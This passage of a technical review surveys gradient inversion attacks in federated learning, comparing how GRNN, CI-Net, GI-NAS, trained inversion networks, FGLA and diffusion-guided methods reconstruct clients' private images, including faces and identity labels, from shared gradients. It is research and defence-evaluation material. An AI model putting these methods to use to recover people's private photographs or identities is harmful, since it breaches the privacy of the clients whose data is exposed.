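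The GRNN paper's PSNR scores do not match its reported pixel errors. One 256 × 256 reconstruction has a mean squared error of 4,107.9 on a scale from 0 to 255, which gives a PSNR of 12.0 dB, but the paper lists 38.3 dB. PSNR recalculated from the errors is about 31 dB for two of the four single images at this size and about 12 dB for the other two. GRNN had a higher SSIM than *Inverting Gradients* on all four.

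#### Recognising people from recovered faces

Ren and colleagues also tested whether a face-recognition network could identify the people in the recovered pictures. They used 100 people from the VGG-Face dataset and kept only the faces that GRNN had recovered successfully. A ResNet-18 recogniser, which identified 97% of the original photographs, gave these results:

| Batch size | Recovered faces | Correct person ranked first | Correct person in the top five |
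|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 30.7% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 1,112 | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| 8 | 2,224 | 6.1% | 22.1% |
| 16 | 4,352 | 2.9% | 22.1% |

Guessing would put the correct person first 1% of the time and in the top five 5% of the time. Single-image reconstructions from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* scored 25.1% and 51.9%, respectively. A second recogniser, DenseNet-121, ranked the correct person first for only 11.5% of GRNN's single-image reconstructions. Ren and colleagues attribute the errors to the recognisers' sensitivity to small changes that people would hardly notice. Since the test left out failed reconstructions, it overstates how often an attack would identify someone from a picture.

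In a face-recognition system, however, the label is the person's identity. For batches of 256 LFW faces, drawn from 5,749 people, GRNN inferred 99.84% of the labels correctly, compared with 79.69% for *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. GRNN could not recover the photographs at that batch size, but a server could still learn who was in the batch from the labels.

### CI-Net: more generator weights than client weights

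*Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea with CI-Net (convolutional inversion network). CI-Net has no label branch, because the attacker infers the labels beforehand, and it uses no total variation or other explicit penalty.

Zhang and colleagues dropped the total variation penalty because it can make a wrong image score better than the private one. The private image has a matching loss of zero but a total variation above zero. Suppose smoothing it by an amount t adds t² to the matching loss and reduces the penalty by 0.1t. The total is then lowest at t = 0.05, a slightly smoothed image. A small penalty causes only a small shift, but they found that the problem could get worse with larger batches.

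#### Reachable, but not unique

The attack can match g exactly only if some setting of the generator's weights produces, from z₀, a batch whose gradient is g. Zhang and colleagues point out that a sufficiently large generator guarantees that such weights exist, because it can produce the private batch itself. As a practical rule, they give the generator more weights than the client model, reasoning that each client weight supplies at most one equation that the generator's weights must satisfy.

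The rule is only a rough guide. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while 128 CIFAR-10 images have 393,216 pixel values. A generator that can set all these values freely could reproduce the private batch regardless of the size of the client's model, so the number of pixel values is arguably a better guide.

Adding weights to the generator cannot make the recovered images unique, because it can only enlarge the set of images the generator can produce. Zhang and colleagues show the problem in a one-layer classifier. With 10 classes and 3,072 pixel values per image, the classifier's weight gradient has 30,720 entries. A batch of 11 images has 33,792 unknown pixel values, so more than one batch can produce the same gradient.

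They found the same problem in a deeper client model. A generator from the GIAS paper, trained for 50,000 steps to match the gradient of 128 CIFAR-10 images, reached an average loss of 0.00005, but many of its images were blurred and unlike the originals. CI-Net relies on its convolutional structure to avoid such images. It enlarges a small grid in stages by copying each value to its neighbours, so adjacent pixels start out alike. Zhang and colleagues removed the residual blocks found in many modern networks because these alter neighbouring values.

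#### What the ablations establish

Zhang and colleagues first varied the generator's width, meaning the number of channels in its layers. With 8 or 16 channels, the generator had fewer weights than the client's network, which had 0.33 million, and it reconstructed the images poorly. With 128 channels, it reached an SSIM close to 1. With 512 channels, it had about 60 times as many weights as the client's network and still worked, though more slowly.

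This shows that the generator must be large enough, but not that the client's size sets the threshold. A wider generator can also produce more kinds of image, and the experiment did not test different clients with the same generator.

They then used one network to recover four CIFAR-10 photographs and four pictures of random noise. The photographs again reached an SSIM close to 1, but the recovered noise was badly distorted, with values from −0.16 to 0.62 instead of the original 0 to 1. A generator that could fit any picture equally well would not show this difference, so the experiment is good evidence for the deep image prior, though noise may also produce a gradient that is harder to match.

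#### Results on large batches

The main test used batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images and averaged results over three client models with different random seeds.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Leakage from Gradients* | 6.13 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| *iDLG* | 6.03 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| *Inverting Gradients* | 8.03 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| GIAS | 11.05 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| CI-Net | 31.40 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

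CI-Net's score of 31.40 dB means a typical pixel is off by about 3% of the brightness range, compared with 28% for GIAS, the next-best attack. Batch size barely affected CI-Net's score, which was 33.72 dB on 64 images and 34.11 dB on 256. On batches of 24 ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels, CI-Net reached 19.64 dB against 8.03 dB for GIAS, though its reconstructions were blurred. Changing the random latent vector made little difference. The attack used about 40% more memory than the pixel-space attacks but still ran on one consumer graphics card.

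Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the client model but replaced its usual activation function with Sigmoid, following *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The rival attacks did badly on the same modified network, so Sigmoid alone does not make a large batch of images recoverable.

### GI-NAS: choosing a generator for each batch

CI-Net uses the same generator design for every batch. *GI-NAS* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested five designs on three batches of ImageNet pictures and found that a different one worked best on each. Its attack therefore chooses the design before fitting the weights.

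1. Assemble 5,000 candidate networks with random weights. All are U-Nets, which shrink their input in stages and then enlarge it again, but they differ in how they enlarge it and in which earlier layers connect directly to later ones.
2. Give every candidate the same latent vector and compute its gradient-matching loss once, without training it.
3. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and train its weights as CI-Net does.

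Five levels allow 25 direct connections, which can form about 33.5 million patterns, so the attack tests only a sample. The loss before training predicts the final PSNR moderately well. Their rank correlation was −0.63 on CIFAR-10 and −0.71 on ImageNet, where −1 would mean that a lower starting loss always gave a higher PSNR. Yu and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this correlation.

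Using this loss to choose from too many candidate networks can lower image quality. In a preliminary test, average PSNR rose from 21.5 dB with one candidate to 24.2 dB with 5,000, then fell to 23.0 dB with 9,000. Yu and colleagues think a very large pool contains networks that happen to start with a low loss but recover images poorly.

The next table gives PSNR in decibels. GIAS used a BigGAN trained on ImageNet.

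| Images | Batch size | GIAS | CI-Net | GI-NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4 | 17.37 | 30.87 | 35.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 96 | 9.30 | 28.97 | 31.80 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 4 | 10.06 | 21.99 | 23.26 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 32 | 10.06 | 16.13 | 20.00 |

Choosing the generator's design added about 5 dB on small CIFAR-10 batches, but CI-Net already had most of the advantage over GIAS. Varying only the connections or only the enlarging operations gave almost the whole gain on CIFAR-10, reaching 35.4 dB in each case. The attack took 57 minutes on CIFAR-10, including 6.6 minutes to test the candidate designs, while GIAS took 215 minutes.

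Yu and colleagues also tested the four defences from the GGL paper, and gave every attack an estimate of what the defence had done. On CIFAR-10, GI-NAS scored above 34 dB under clipping, sparsification and Soteria. It scored 39.87 dB with 90% of the gradient deleted, which was higher than its score with no defence and suggests that scores vary considerably between test runs.

Strong random noise in the gradient reduced GI-NAS's PSNR to 10.5 dB on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 dB on ImageNet. GGL had better SSIM and LPIPS under this noise because its pretrained generator still produced natural-looking images, though they looked quite unlike the originals. An untrained generator has no learned image prior to compensate for such a noisy gradient.

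GI-NAS adopted the ResNet-18 client and preprocessing of earlier attacks, citing *Deep Leakage from Gradients* and CI-Net. The paper does not name the client's activation function, but it was probably Sigmoid, which both cited attacks used.

Three members of the CI-Net team also worked on GIRG, a related attack that uses a conditional generative model (Sotthiwat, Zhen and colleagues, *Generative Image Reconstruction from Gradients*). Like CI-Net, it was designed for large batches and high resolutions without prior knowledge of the clients' data. CI-Net remained a standard attack for testing defences. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) used it to test a defence designed against GAN-based attacks, and reported that the defence also works against an untrained network.

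### CI-Net fails without Sigmoid

Guo and colleagues ran CI-Net against ResNet-18 clients with six activation functions. It gave satisfactory reconstructions with Sigmoid and failed with the other five:

- ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero
- leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead
- RReLU, which draws that slope at random
- GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU
- Tanh, an S-shaped curve like Sigmoid but steeper

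Since few current image models use Sigmoid, they concluded that this kind of attack poses little threat and advised clients to avoid the function.

Ren and colleagues had used Sigmoid for a different reason, given in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*: gradient matching needs a twice-differentiable client model. They expected GRNN to work on ReLU networks too if a smooth approximation replaced ReLU. CI-Net's failure with GELU casts doubt on that, though GRNN has a different generator and loss. Tanh is also smooth, so smoothness alone cannot explain the result.

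Guo and colleagues propose another explanation. They measured the inputs to the activation functions, found that most lay between −2 and 2, and observed that Sigmoid is nearly a straight line over that range. They think a nearly linear client model is easier to invert.

#### Testing the explanation

The sigmoid function is σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). It rises from 0.119 at u = −2 to 0.881 at u = 2. If inputs are spread evenly over this range, the best straight line accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the output. The table gives the same calculation for the other functions, along with each one's lowest and highest slope over the range.

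| Activation | Variation a straight line captures | Lowest and highest slope | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 99.5% | 0.105 and 0.25 | Works |
| Tanh | 96.7% | 0.07 and 1 | Fails |
| RReLU, negative slope from 1/8 to 1/3 | 87–94% | 1/8 to 1/3, and 1 | Fails |
| Leaky ReLU, negative slope 0.01 | 81% | 0.01 and 1 | Fails |
| ReLU | 80% | 0 and 1 | Fails |
| GELU | 79% | −0.13 and 1.13 | Fails |

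Sigmoid is the most linear of the six, but Tanh is nearly as linear and still fails. Depth may explain why such a small gap matters, because ResNet-18 applies its activation function 17 times in succession. If the percentages multiplied, 92% would remain for Sigmoid, 56% for Tanh and 2% for ReLU. That estimate is crude, but the slopes show a similar pattern. Computing a gradient multiplies the slopes of successive layers, and across this range Sigmoid's slope varies by a factor of 2.4 and Tanh's by a factor of 14.

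Tanh and Sigmoid also have the same shape at different scales, because tanh(u) = 2σ(2u) − 1. Tanh between −1 and 1 is exactly as linear as Sigmoid between −2 and 2. If linearity is the cause, CI-Net should start to work on a Tanh client whose inputs are half as large, and should perform poorly on a Sigmoid client whose inputs are twice as large. Either experiment would test this more directly than comparing six functions that differ in several ways at once.

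Linearity can't be the whole explanation, however. In a client made entirely of linear layers, however deep, the weight gradient for a batch depends on the images only through the sum

Σ_j δ_j x_jᵀ

where δ_j is the derivative of image j's loss with respect to the class scores. For CIFAR-10 this sum contains 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 numbers. No attack could recover 128 separate images, with their 393,216 pixel values, from so little information unless it already knew a great deal about them. CI-Net recovered them at 31 dB.

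The extra information must come from the client model's nonlinear parts, including the Sigmoid's curvature and the batch normalisation layers. Sigmoid may therefore suit the attack because it is close enough to linear for the search to make progress, while still curved enough to help tell the images in a batch apart. Guo and colleagues' experiments do not separate these two effects.

The length of the search may also matter. Guo and colleagues stopped CI-Net after 2,000 steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues plotted one of their own tests over 5,000. A longer search might improve the results with other activation functions, but it would also give the generator more time to fit noise.

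### How far "only with Sigmoid" extends

Guo and colleagues list dependence on Sigmoid as a general property of generator-parameter optimisation, but they varied the activation function only for CI-Net. Their experiments with vision transformers suggest that this generalisation is too broad.

Vision transformers normally use GELU, one of the activation functions on which CI-Net failed. The clients fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains and shares only a small set of added weights. The attack fitted a generator's weights to the resulting gradients, with penalties for total variation and for mismatched edges between image patches. It scored 13.96 dB on single CIFAR-10 images and 12.38 dB on single ImageNet images. Guo and colleagues judged that it breached privacy only at low resolution.

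Even where CI-Net fails on a client without Sigmoid, the gradient can contain enough information for a recognisable reconstruction, at least for one small image. In the same evaluation, *Inverting Gradients* reached 22.03 dB on single CIFAR-10 images from an untrained ResNet-18, without a generator.

Near-exact recovery of large batches therefore seems to depend on Sigmoid, but not every attack that fits a generator's weights does. CI-Net's scores above 30 dB came from clients altered to use Sigmoid, and GI-NAS's probably did too. Weight fitting stayed below 14 dB against the vision transformers, even on single images.

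## Training a network to turn gradients into images

A server that knows the client model can compute the gradient of any image it owns, so each image gives it a training example for the inversion network.

1. Take the client model's current weights θ and an auxiliary dataset of pictures that resemble the clients' own.
2. Compute the gradient F(x) of each auxiliary picture x.
3. Train a network h to return x when it receives F(x).
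4. Give h the client's gradient g and keep the output h(g) as the reconstruction.

Step 3 solves

min over h of E[ℓ(h(F(x)), x)]

where E is the average over the auxiliary dataset and ℓ measures the difference between two pictures. Unlike most gradient matching, training h never requires differentiating a gradient, so the client model can use ReLU. Nor does the attacker need a total variation penalty, because h learns what images look like from the auxiliary pictures.

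Nearly all the computing time goes into training the network before the attack. Wu and colleagues took about an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card to train a network for CIFAR-10, after which each reconstruction needs a single pass through it. The training run takes about as long as six GIFD searches on batches of four, although the images and probably the hardware differed. All clients in a round receive the same θ, so one trained network can invert all their gradients. This makes the method far more useful for reconstructing thousands of photographs than for reconstructing one.

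### Learning to Invert

In *Learning to Invert*, the attacker held the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the clients' private images came from the same dataset's separate test set. The client model was either a LeNet with 15,000 weights or a ResNet20 with 270,000. The server received the gradient of one image or the combined gradient of four.

The inversion network has three fully connected layers. It takes the gradient as one long list of numbers and outputs 3,072 pixel values per image. Its first hidden layer has 3,000 units, so that layer alone would need 810 million weights to process a full ResNet20 gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore shrink large gradients by feature hashing, which randomly assigns each entry to one of a fixed number of bins and adds up the entries in each bin. If 0.3 and −0.2 fall into the same bin, the network receives only their sum, 0.1. The assignment never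 changes, so the network can still learn how each bin's sum relates to the image. For ResNet20, they use half as many bins as gradient entries.

Batches need a special loss because a gradient does not record the order of its images. Suppose a batch contains pictures A and B. The training data might list them as (A, B) one time and (B, A) another, with the same gradient. A loss that insisted on the listed order would push both outputs towards the average of A and B. Wu and colleagues instead compare the outputs with every possible order and count only the best one:

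ℓ = min over π of Σ_i ‖h(g)_i − x_π(i)‖²

Here π is an ordering of the batch and h(g)_i is the ith output picture. Four images have 24 orderings.

Wu and colleagues attack defended gradients by applying the same defence to every auxiliary gradient and training the network on the defended versions. The attacker therefore needs to know which defence the client uses and how strong it is. Unlike GGL, the trained network can handle random noise without the attacker knowing which values the client drew, because it is trained on many noisy gradients paired with clean images and learns an estimate that works well on average.

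They tried three defences: replacing each gradient entry with its sign, deleting the smallest 99% of entries, and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels for 1,000 single images.

| Client model | Defence | *Inverting Gradients* | Jeon and colleagues | *Learning to Invert* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | None | 22.3 | 33.4 | 24.8 |
| LeNet | Signs only | 10.0 | 13.6 | 19.0 |
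| LeNet | 99% deleted | 8.8 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| LeNet | Noise | 8.3 | 9.4 | 20.2 |
| ResNet20 | None | 9.3 | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| ResNet20 | Signs only | 8.4 | 10.4 | 19.4 |
| ResNet20 | 99% deleted | 7.7 | 6.3 | 17.0 |
| ResNet20 | Noise | 8.9 | 6.5 | 17.4 |

The trained network came first in every row except the undefended LeNet, where Jeon and colleagues' generator attack was far more accurate. Its result against noise is the most striking, because earlier researchers had thought this amount of noise was enough to stop gradient inversion.

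Some of the trained network's lead comes from how each method fails. CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker who ignored the gradient and always returned the average CIFAR-10 image would score roughly 12 dB. A network trained on squared error learns to do at least that well, whereas a failed search can end in coloured speckle and score 6 or 8 dB. The relevant baseline for the trained network is therefore 12 dB, which it beat by 4 to 13 dB on single images.

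The results for batches of four are less clear. With LeNet, the network still reached 15.6 to 19.5 dB. With ResNet20, the paper reports PSNRs of 12.3 to 12.6 dB, hardly better than the average picture, but also mean squared errors of 0.035 to 0.039. Those errors correspond to at least 14.1 dB, because averaging PSNR over images can't give a lower figure than converting their average error, so one of the two sets of numbers must be wrong.

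#### Limits of the network and of its rivals

On ResNet20, the network did better with only the signs of the gradient (19.4 dB) than with the full gradient (18.0 dB). The full gradient determines the signs, so it contains at least as much information, and the network must have failed to use some of it. Entries that are all +1 or −1 may be easier for such a network to learn from than entries of very different sizes. A better design could probably recover more from the undefended gradient, so these scores should not be read as the most that a gradient reveals.

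The rival attacks may also have performed better with different objectives. Wu and colleagues adapted the attacks' objectives to the defences, for example by ignoring deleted entries when comparing gradients, but a search can be very sensitive to the choice of objective. In their own experiments on text, a search-based attack recovered 74% of the words and word fragments from full gradients and 100% from the gradients' signs alone. They concluded that the substitute objective happened to suit the task better than the original.

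The 9.3 dB for *Inverting Gradients* on an undefended ResNet20 looks particularly low. In *Cracking Federated Privacy* (2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on 20 CIFAR-10 pictures with a ResNet-18 client and got averages between 22.7 and 37.9 dB, depending on how they drew the client model's initial random weights. Their own attack, which also searches pixels and uses no auxiliary data, raised the PSNR from 25.4 to as much as 47.7 dB under unfavourable initial weights. Wu and colleagues used different networks and pictures, but a well-tuned search can evidently do much better on undefended single images than the *Learning to Invert* table suggests.

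Zhu, Yang and colleagues also found that *Inverting Gradients* did worse when more of the gradient's entries were zero, which fits its poor results on gradients with 99% of the entries deleted. The case for a trained network is therefore strongest when gradients are defended, because the attacker can learn the defence's effect from examples instead of designing an objective around it.

### Why squared error produces blur

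Wu and colleagues trained the network h to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true picture. When several pictures fit the same gradient, outputting their average gives a lower expected loss than outputting any one of them.

To see why, fix a gradient g and let m = E[x | g], the average of all pictures that could have produced g, weighted by how likely each one is in the auxiliary data. For any output v,

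E[‖x − v‖² | g] = E[‖x − m‖² | g] + ‖v − m‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = m. The best possible output is therefore the average m, even if no real picture looks like it.

If two equally likely two-pixel pictures, (1, 0) and (0, 1), give the same gradient, training on squared error leads the network to return their average, (0.5, 0.5), which is a uniform grey. The grey picture has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 whichever picture is the real one. Returning one of the two sharp pictures would give an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.

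In a photograph, the same averaging softens edges whose position is uncertain and removes fine texture. If the left-hand picture were nine times as likely as the other, the best output would be (0.9, 0.1), mostly the likelier picture with a faint trace of the other. Where only one picture fits the gradient, the average is that picture, without blur. A real network may also produce blur because it can't extract all the information in the gradient, as the results with signs suggest.

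A latent-vector search makes the opposite kind of error. Its output is like the sharp guess in the two-pixel case, which looks more convincing than the grey picture but has twice the expected squared error.

### FGLA: recovering features before pictures

The network in *Learning to Invert* has to separate the images in a batch and reconstruct them at the same time. Its output grows with the batch size, and Wu and colleagues expected larger batches to make learning harder. *Fast Generation-Based Gradient Leakage Attacks against Highly Compressed Gradients* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called FGLA, which separates the images algebraically and then decodes each one with a trained network.

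The algebra applies to the client model's last layer, which is fully connected. The layers before it turn image j into a list of features v_j, and the last layer turns those features into class scores. Let p_jc be the probability that the model gives to class c for image j. For a batch of B images, the last layer's weight gradient for class c is

g_W,c = (1/B) Σ_j (p_jc − 1[y_j = c]) v_j

where 1[y_j = c] is 1 if image j belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. The bias gradient g_b,c is the same sum without v_j.

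For a single image, dividing g_W,c by g_b,c gives its features exactly, just as division recovered the pixels in the fully connected layer described at the start. In a batch, each gradient sums contributions from all the images, so the other images interfere. Suppose an untrained model gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001, and only one of 64 images belongs to class c. That image has a weight of −0.999 in the sum, while the other 63 have a combined weight of 0.063. With 100 classes, the weights would be −0.99 and 0.63, and division would give badly mixed features.

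FGLA estimates the interference from the classes that do not occur in the batch. Their gradients contain no −1 term, only the small contributions that every image makes to every class. The attack averages these gradients, multiplies the average by (B − 1)/B to allow for one image fewer, subtracts it from the gradient for class c, and then divides:

v̂_j = (g_W,c − r ḡ_W) / (g_b,c − r ḡ_b), with r = (B − 1)/B

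Here ḡ_W and ḡ_b are the averages over the absent classes. If all class probabilities are equal, the remaining error in v̂_j is (v_j − v̄)/(C − 1), where v̄ is the batch average of the features and C is the number of classes. This error is about 1% of the difference between the image's features and the batch average for 100 classes, and about 0.1% for 1,000.

Xue and colleagues train the generator on image features rather than gradients. They remove the client model's last layer, pass auxiliary images through the remaining layers to obtain their features, and train the generator to reconstruct the images from those features, using mean squared error. In the attack, the generator receives v̂_j in place of these features. Reconstructing a whole batch takes a few milliseconds.

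Compression should do limited damage to the features. With 64 images, 1,000 classes and equal probabilities, the entries for a class in the batch are about 15 times as large as those for an absent class, so a client that keeps only its largest entries will tend to keep those used by FGLA. Without the smaller entries, the interference can't be estimated, but it is small when there are many classes.

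The method depends on each image having a different label. If two images belong to the same class, both contribute to the same row of the gradient, and the division returns a mixture of their features. Training the client model also makes the approximation less accurate, because a trained model gives some wrong classes much higher probabilities than others, so the absent classes no longer represent class c well. The released code offers ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256 as test data, all with at least 100 classes, which suits the approximation and makes repeated labels less common.

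The features also limit what the generator can restore. A ResNet-18 reduces a picture to 512 features before its last layer, while a 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 values. The layers in between discard much of the detail that does not help classification, so many pictures have nearly the same features. Training with squared error makes the generator return something close to the average of those pictures. FGLA can therefore separate a batch almost perfectly and still produce blurred pictures.

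### Shaping the network like the client model

The fully connected network in *Learning to Invert* receives the gradient with no indication of which entries belong to which layer. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) builds the layer structure into its inversion network, whose layout follows the client model's backpropagation in reverse.

Backpropagation is the procedure that computes a gradient, working from the loss back to the first layer. For a single image, the weight gradient of a fully connected layer is the matrix δaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. If the attacker knows δ, the input follows from

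a = (δaᵀ)ᵀ δ / ‖δ‖²

For δ = (1, 2) and an input of 0.3, the gradient is (0.3, 0.6), and the formula gives (0.3 + 1.2)/5 = 0.3, recovering the input. The gradients of successive layers therefore constrain one another in a regular way. A network built with this structure does not need to learn it from examples, but it must still learn what the formula leaves out, such as convolutions and the mixing of images in a batch.

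In *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, as in *Learning to Invert*, the attacker trains the network in advance and then needs only the gradient. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* also uses the network's output, instead of random noise, as the starting image for gradient-matching attacks. The search then converges faster and produces a better image than it would alone. The combination makes sense because the trained network quickly finds the broad content but loses fine detail under squared error, while a search can restore detail if it starts close enough to the right answer. However, the combined attack loses part of the speed advantage because the attacker must again run a search for each gradient. *GUIDE* instead improves another attack's output by passing it to a denoising model.

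### How closely the auxiliary data must match

Guo and colleagues consider the auxiliary dataset the main weakness of this approach. They ran *Learning to Invert* with a fully connected inversion network and found that it approximated the original pictures, not just their subjects, though the visual quality was low. Larger batches, higher resolution, repeated labels, more complicated client models and several local training steps all made the results worse. They called the performance unsatisfactory even with well-matched auxiliary data, and doubted that a server could find such data.

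Wu and colleagues measured how much data the attack needs, using single images and a LeNet client. With 5,000 auxiliary pictures, the network did nearly as well as with all 50,000. With only 500, it still had a lower error on defended gradients than the two rival attacks. The attack therefore needs fairly little data, at least for small pictures.

The kind of data matters more. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes in half and trained the client model only on the first half. When all of the attacker's pictures came from the second half, the reconstructions had a very high error. Replacing just 1% of them (250 pictures) with pictures from the first half brought the error below that of the rival attacks on defended gradients. When only the signs of the gradients were shared, the mean squared error was at most 0.02, compared with 0.091 for Jeon and colleagues' attack and 0.116 for *Inverting Gradients*.

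The sign that marks the correct class in a gradient may partly explain this sharp change. A network trained only on the second half has had no training gradients in which a first-half class is correct, and 250 pictures supply examples of every missing class.

Wu and colleagues also found a method that partly helps an attacker who has no pictures of the right classes. They convert the available pictures into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of smooth and rapidly varying patterns. They measure the mean and variance of each frequency, draw random values from normal distributions with the same means and variances, and convert these values back into pictures. The new pictures contain no real objects but have the balance of broad shapes and fine detail found in photographs. Adding them to the auxiliary data reduced the mean squared error on undefended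 gradients to 0.015, compared with 0.004 for a network trained on matching data. Using random pixel values instead of random frequencies gave an error of 0.045.

| Defence | Frequency-based data added, no matching classes | Jeon and colleagues, matching data |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 0.036 | 0.091 |
| 99% deleted | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Noise | 0.029 | 0.124 |

These mean squared errors (lower is better) show that an attacker can recover something without having pictures of the private classes. But both halves of CIFAR-10 contain small colour photographs that the same researchers collected and processed in the same way. Because only the objects differ, the test doesn't show what would happen if the attacker had holiday photographs and the clients had X-rays.

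As with pretrained generators, similar data are easy to find for faces and hard to find for rare medical scans. A company that runs federated learning may also keep a small test set to check its model's accuracy, and a few hundred suitable pictures could be enough to train the inversion network.

Auxiliary data can also help the attacker judge how far to trust a reconstruction. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, point out that researchers score their attacks against the original images, which a real attacker does not have. They argue that existing attacks can't certify that a reconstruction is correct without prior knowledge of the data. An attacker with auxiliary pictures can set some aside, reconstruct them from their gradients and measure the error. The average error indicates how accurate the attack is on similar pictures, but it can't confirm any single reconstruction.

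### When the client model changes

A trained inversion model learns to undo F for one set of client weights. The server updates those weights after each round of federated learning, so the same image then produces a different gradient.

Suppose a client model has one weight, θ, and its gradient for a one-pixel image is F(x) = θx. An inversion network trained at θ = 2 learns to halve the gradient. If the next round changes θ to 2.2, an image with brightness 0.5 produces a gradient of 1.1, and the old network returns 0.55. The error grows as θ moves further from 2. FGLA's division step works with any weights, but its generator has a similar problem because it was trained to decode the features of one version of the client model.

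This is less of an obstacle because an attacker does not have to work in real time. The server can save the weights and the clients' gradients from a single round and train the inversion network afterwards. It needs a new network for each round it attacks, but not for each client. Continuing to train the previous network should be quicker than starting again when the weights have changed only slightly.

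*Gradient Inversion Transcript* tested its network when the client model used in training differed from the one under attack, and reports that the network is robust to this mismatch. It reports similar robustness to inaccurate gradients and to shifts in the data. Small changes in the client model between rounds may therefore not require retraining the network.

Guo and colleagues found that the client model's training state has little effect on *Learning to Invert*. This finding is about whether gradients from a trained client are harder to invert than gradients from an untrained one, not whether a network trained to invert one kind can invert the other. Gradients from a well-trained client are harder for pixel-space attacks to invert because different pictures produce more similar gradients. An inversion network that learns from those gradients can adjust to their smaller differences, which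 may be why the client's training state affects it less.

FedAvg gives the attacker more work in each round, because producing matching training examples means simulating the client's local steps on groups of auxiliary images. The attacker has to know or guess the client's step size, batch size and number of passes, and each example takes longer to compute.

A malicious server can avoid the problem by choosing the client model itself. Diana and colleagues describe attacks in which the server uses auxiliary data to train an encoder and a secret decoder together. The server sends the encoder to the clients as the global model, so the decoder always matches the client model. It then applies the decoder to the updates the clients return to recover their data.

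## Using diffusion models as the generator

A GAN produces its picture in one pass. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over hundreds of steps. Its training uses photographs with noise mixed in:

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε

Here x₀ is the clean photograph, ε is random noise, and α_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. A network learns to predict ε from x_t, and the model then generates pictures by running the process backwards from pure noise.

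An attacker who searches a GAN's latent vector can change only the generator's input. A diffusion model produces a noisy image at every step, and the attacker can adjust each one to bring the final image's gradient closer to the gradient the client shared. Each noisy image has as many values as the final image, so the limits on a GAN's range do not apply in the same way.

### Guiding each step with the gradient

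Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction*, leave the diffusion model's weights alone and steer its output:

1. Draw an image of pure noise.
2. Predict the noise ε̂ in the current image x_t, and remove it all at once to estimate the clean picture: x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε̂) / √α_t.
3. Run this estimate through the client model and compute its gradient, F(x̂₀).
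4. Measure the distance ‖F(x̂₀) − g‖, and differentiate it with respect to x_t.
5. Take the diffusion model's ordinary denoising step, then nudge the result in the direction that reduces the distance.
6. Return to step 2 until no noise remains.

Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.5, α_t is 0.64 and the noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the model predicts the noise correctly, step 2 returns 0.5. If it predicts a noise of 0.9, the estimate is 0.575, and the comparison with g supplies a correction.

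The estimate in step 2 is an average of all the clean pictures that could have produced x_t, but its gradient is not the average of their gradients. If a pixel x is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and its gradient is x², the average gradient is 0.5, but the average pixel value, 0.5, gives a gradient of 0.25. This error should matter most in the early steps, when many pictures are still consistent with x_t.

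The size of the nudge also matters. On one client model, PSNR rose from 28.0 dB at a setting of 30 to 39.8 dB at 230, then fell to 22.2 dB at 310. An attacker would have to tune the size on other pictures, as with GIFD's settings.

A second version fixes the length of each step. Random noise in a 256 × 256 colour image almost always has a length close to √196,608, or 443, times its standard deviation. The attack takes a step of about that length but turns it partly towards the direction that best reduces the mismatch. It reached 41.1 dB at a guidance rate of 0.2 and 35.1 dB at a rate of 1, where 0 means a random direction and 1 means full guidance.

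### The client model decides the result

Huang and colleagues attacked 256 × 256 portraits from CelebA-HQ, using five client models with random weights. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

| Client model | Simple nudge | Fixed-length step |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | 46.15 | 43.42 |
| Four fully connected layers | 44.18 | 45.12 |
| Five fully connected layers | 34.31 | 45.05 |
| Two convolutional layers, then fully connected layers | 37.35 | 38.53 |
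| ResNet9 | 10.17 | 10.22 |

A different face would not score 34 dB, so the attack recovered the individual photograph in the first four rows. But an attacker does not need a diffusion model for the first three, because dividing the first layer's gradients already returns the pixels.

The convolutional client is nearly as exposed. It passes roughly half a million features to a fully connected layer, and the same division recovers those features, which outnumber the image's 196,608 pixel values. ResNet9 averages its features over the whole picture before its last layer, so the division can't recover as much detail. The attack failed on ResNet9, with a typical pixel off by 31% of the brightness range. These results therefore show that guided sampling can use a very informative gradient, but they don't show that a diffusion model can make up for a less informative one.

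### Fine-tuning a diffusion model for each gradient

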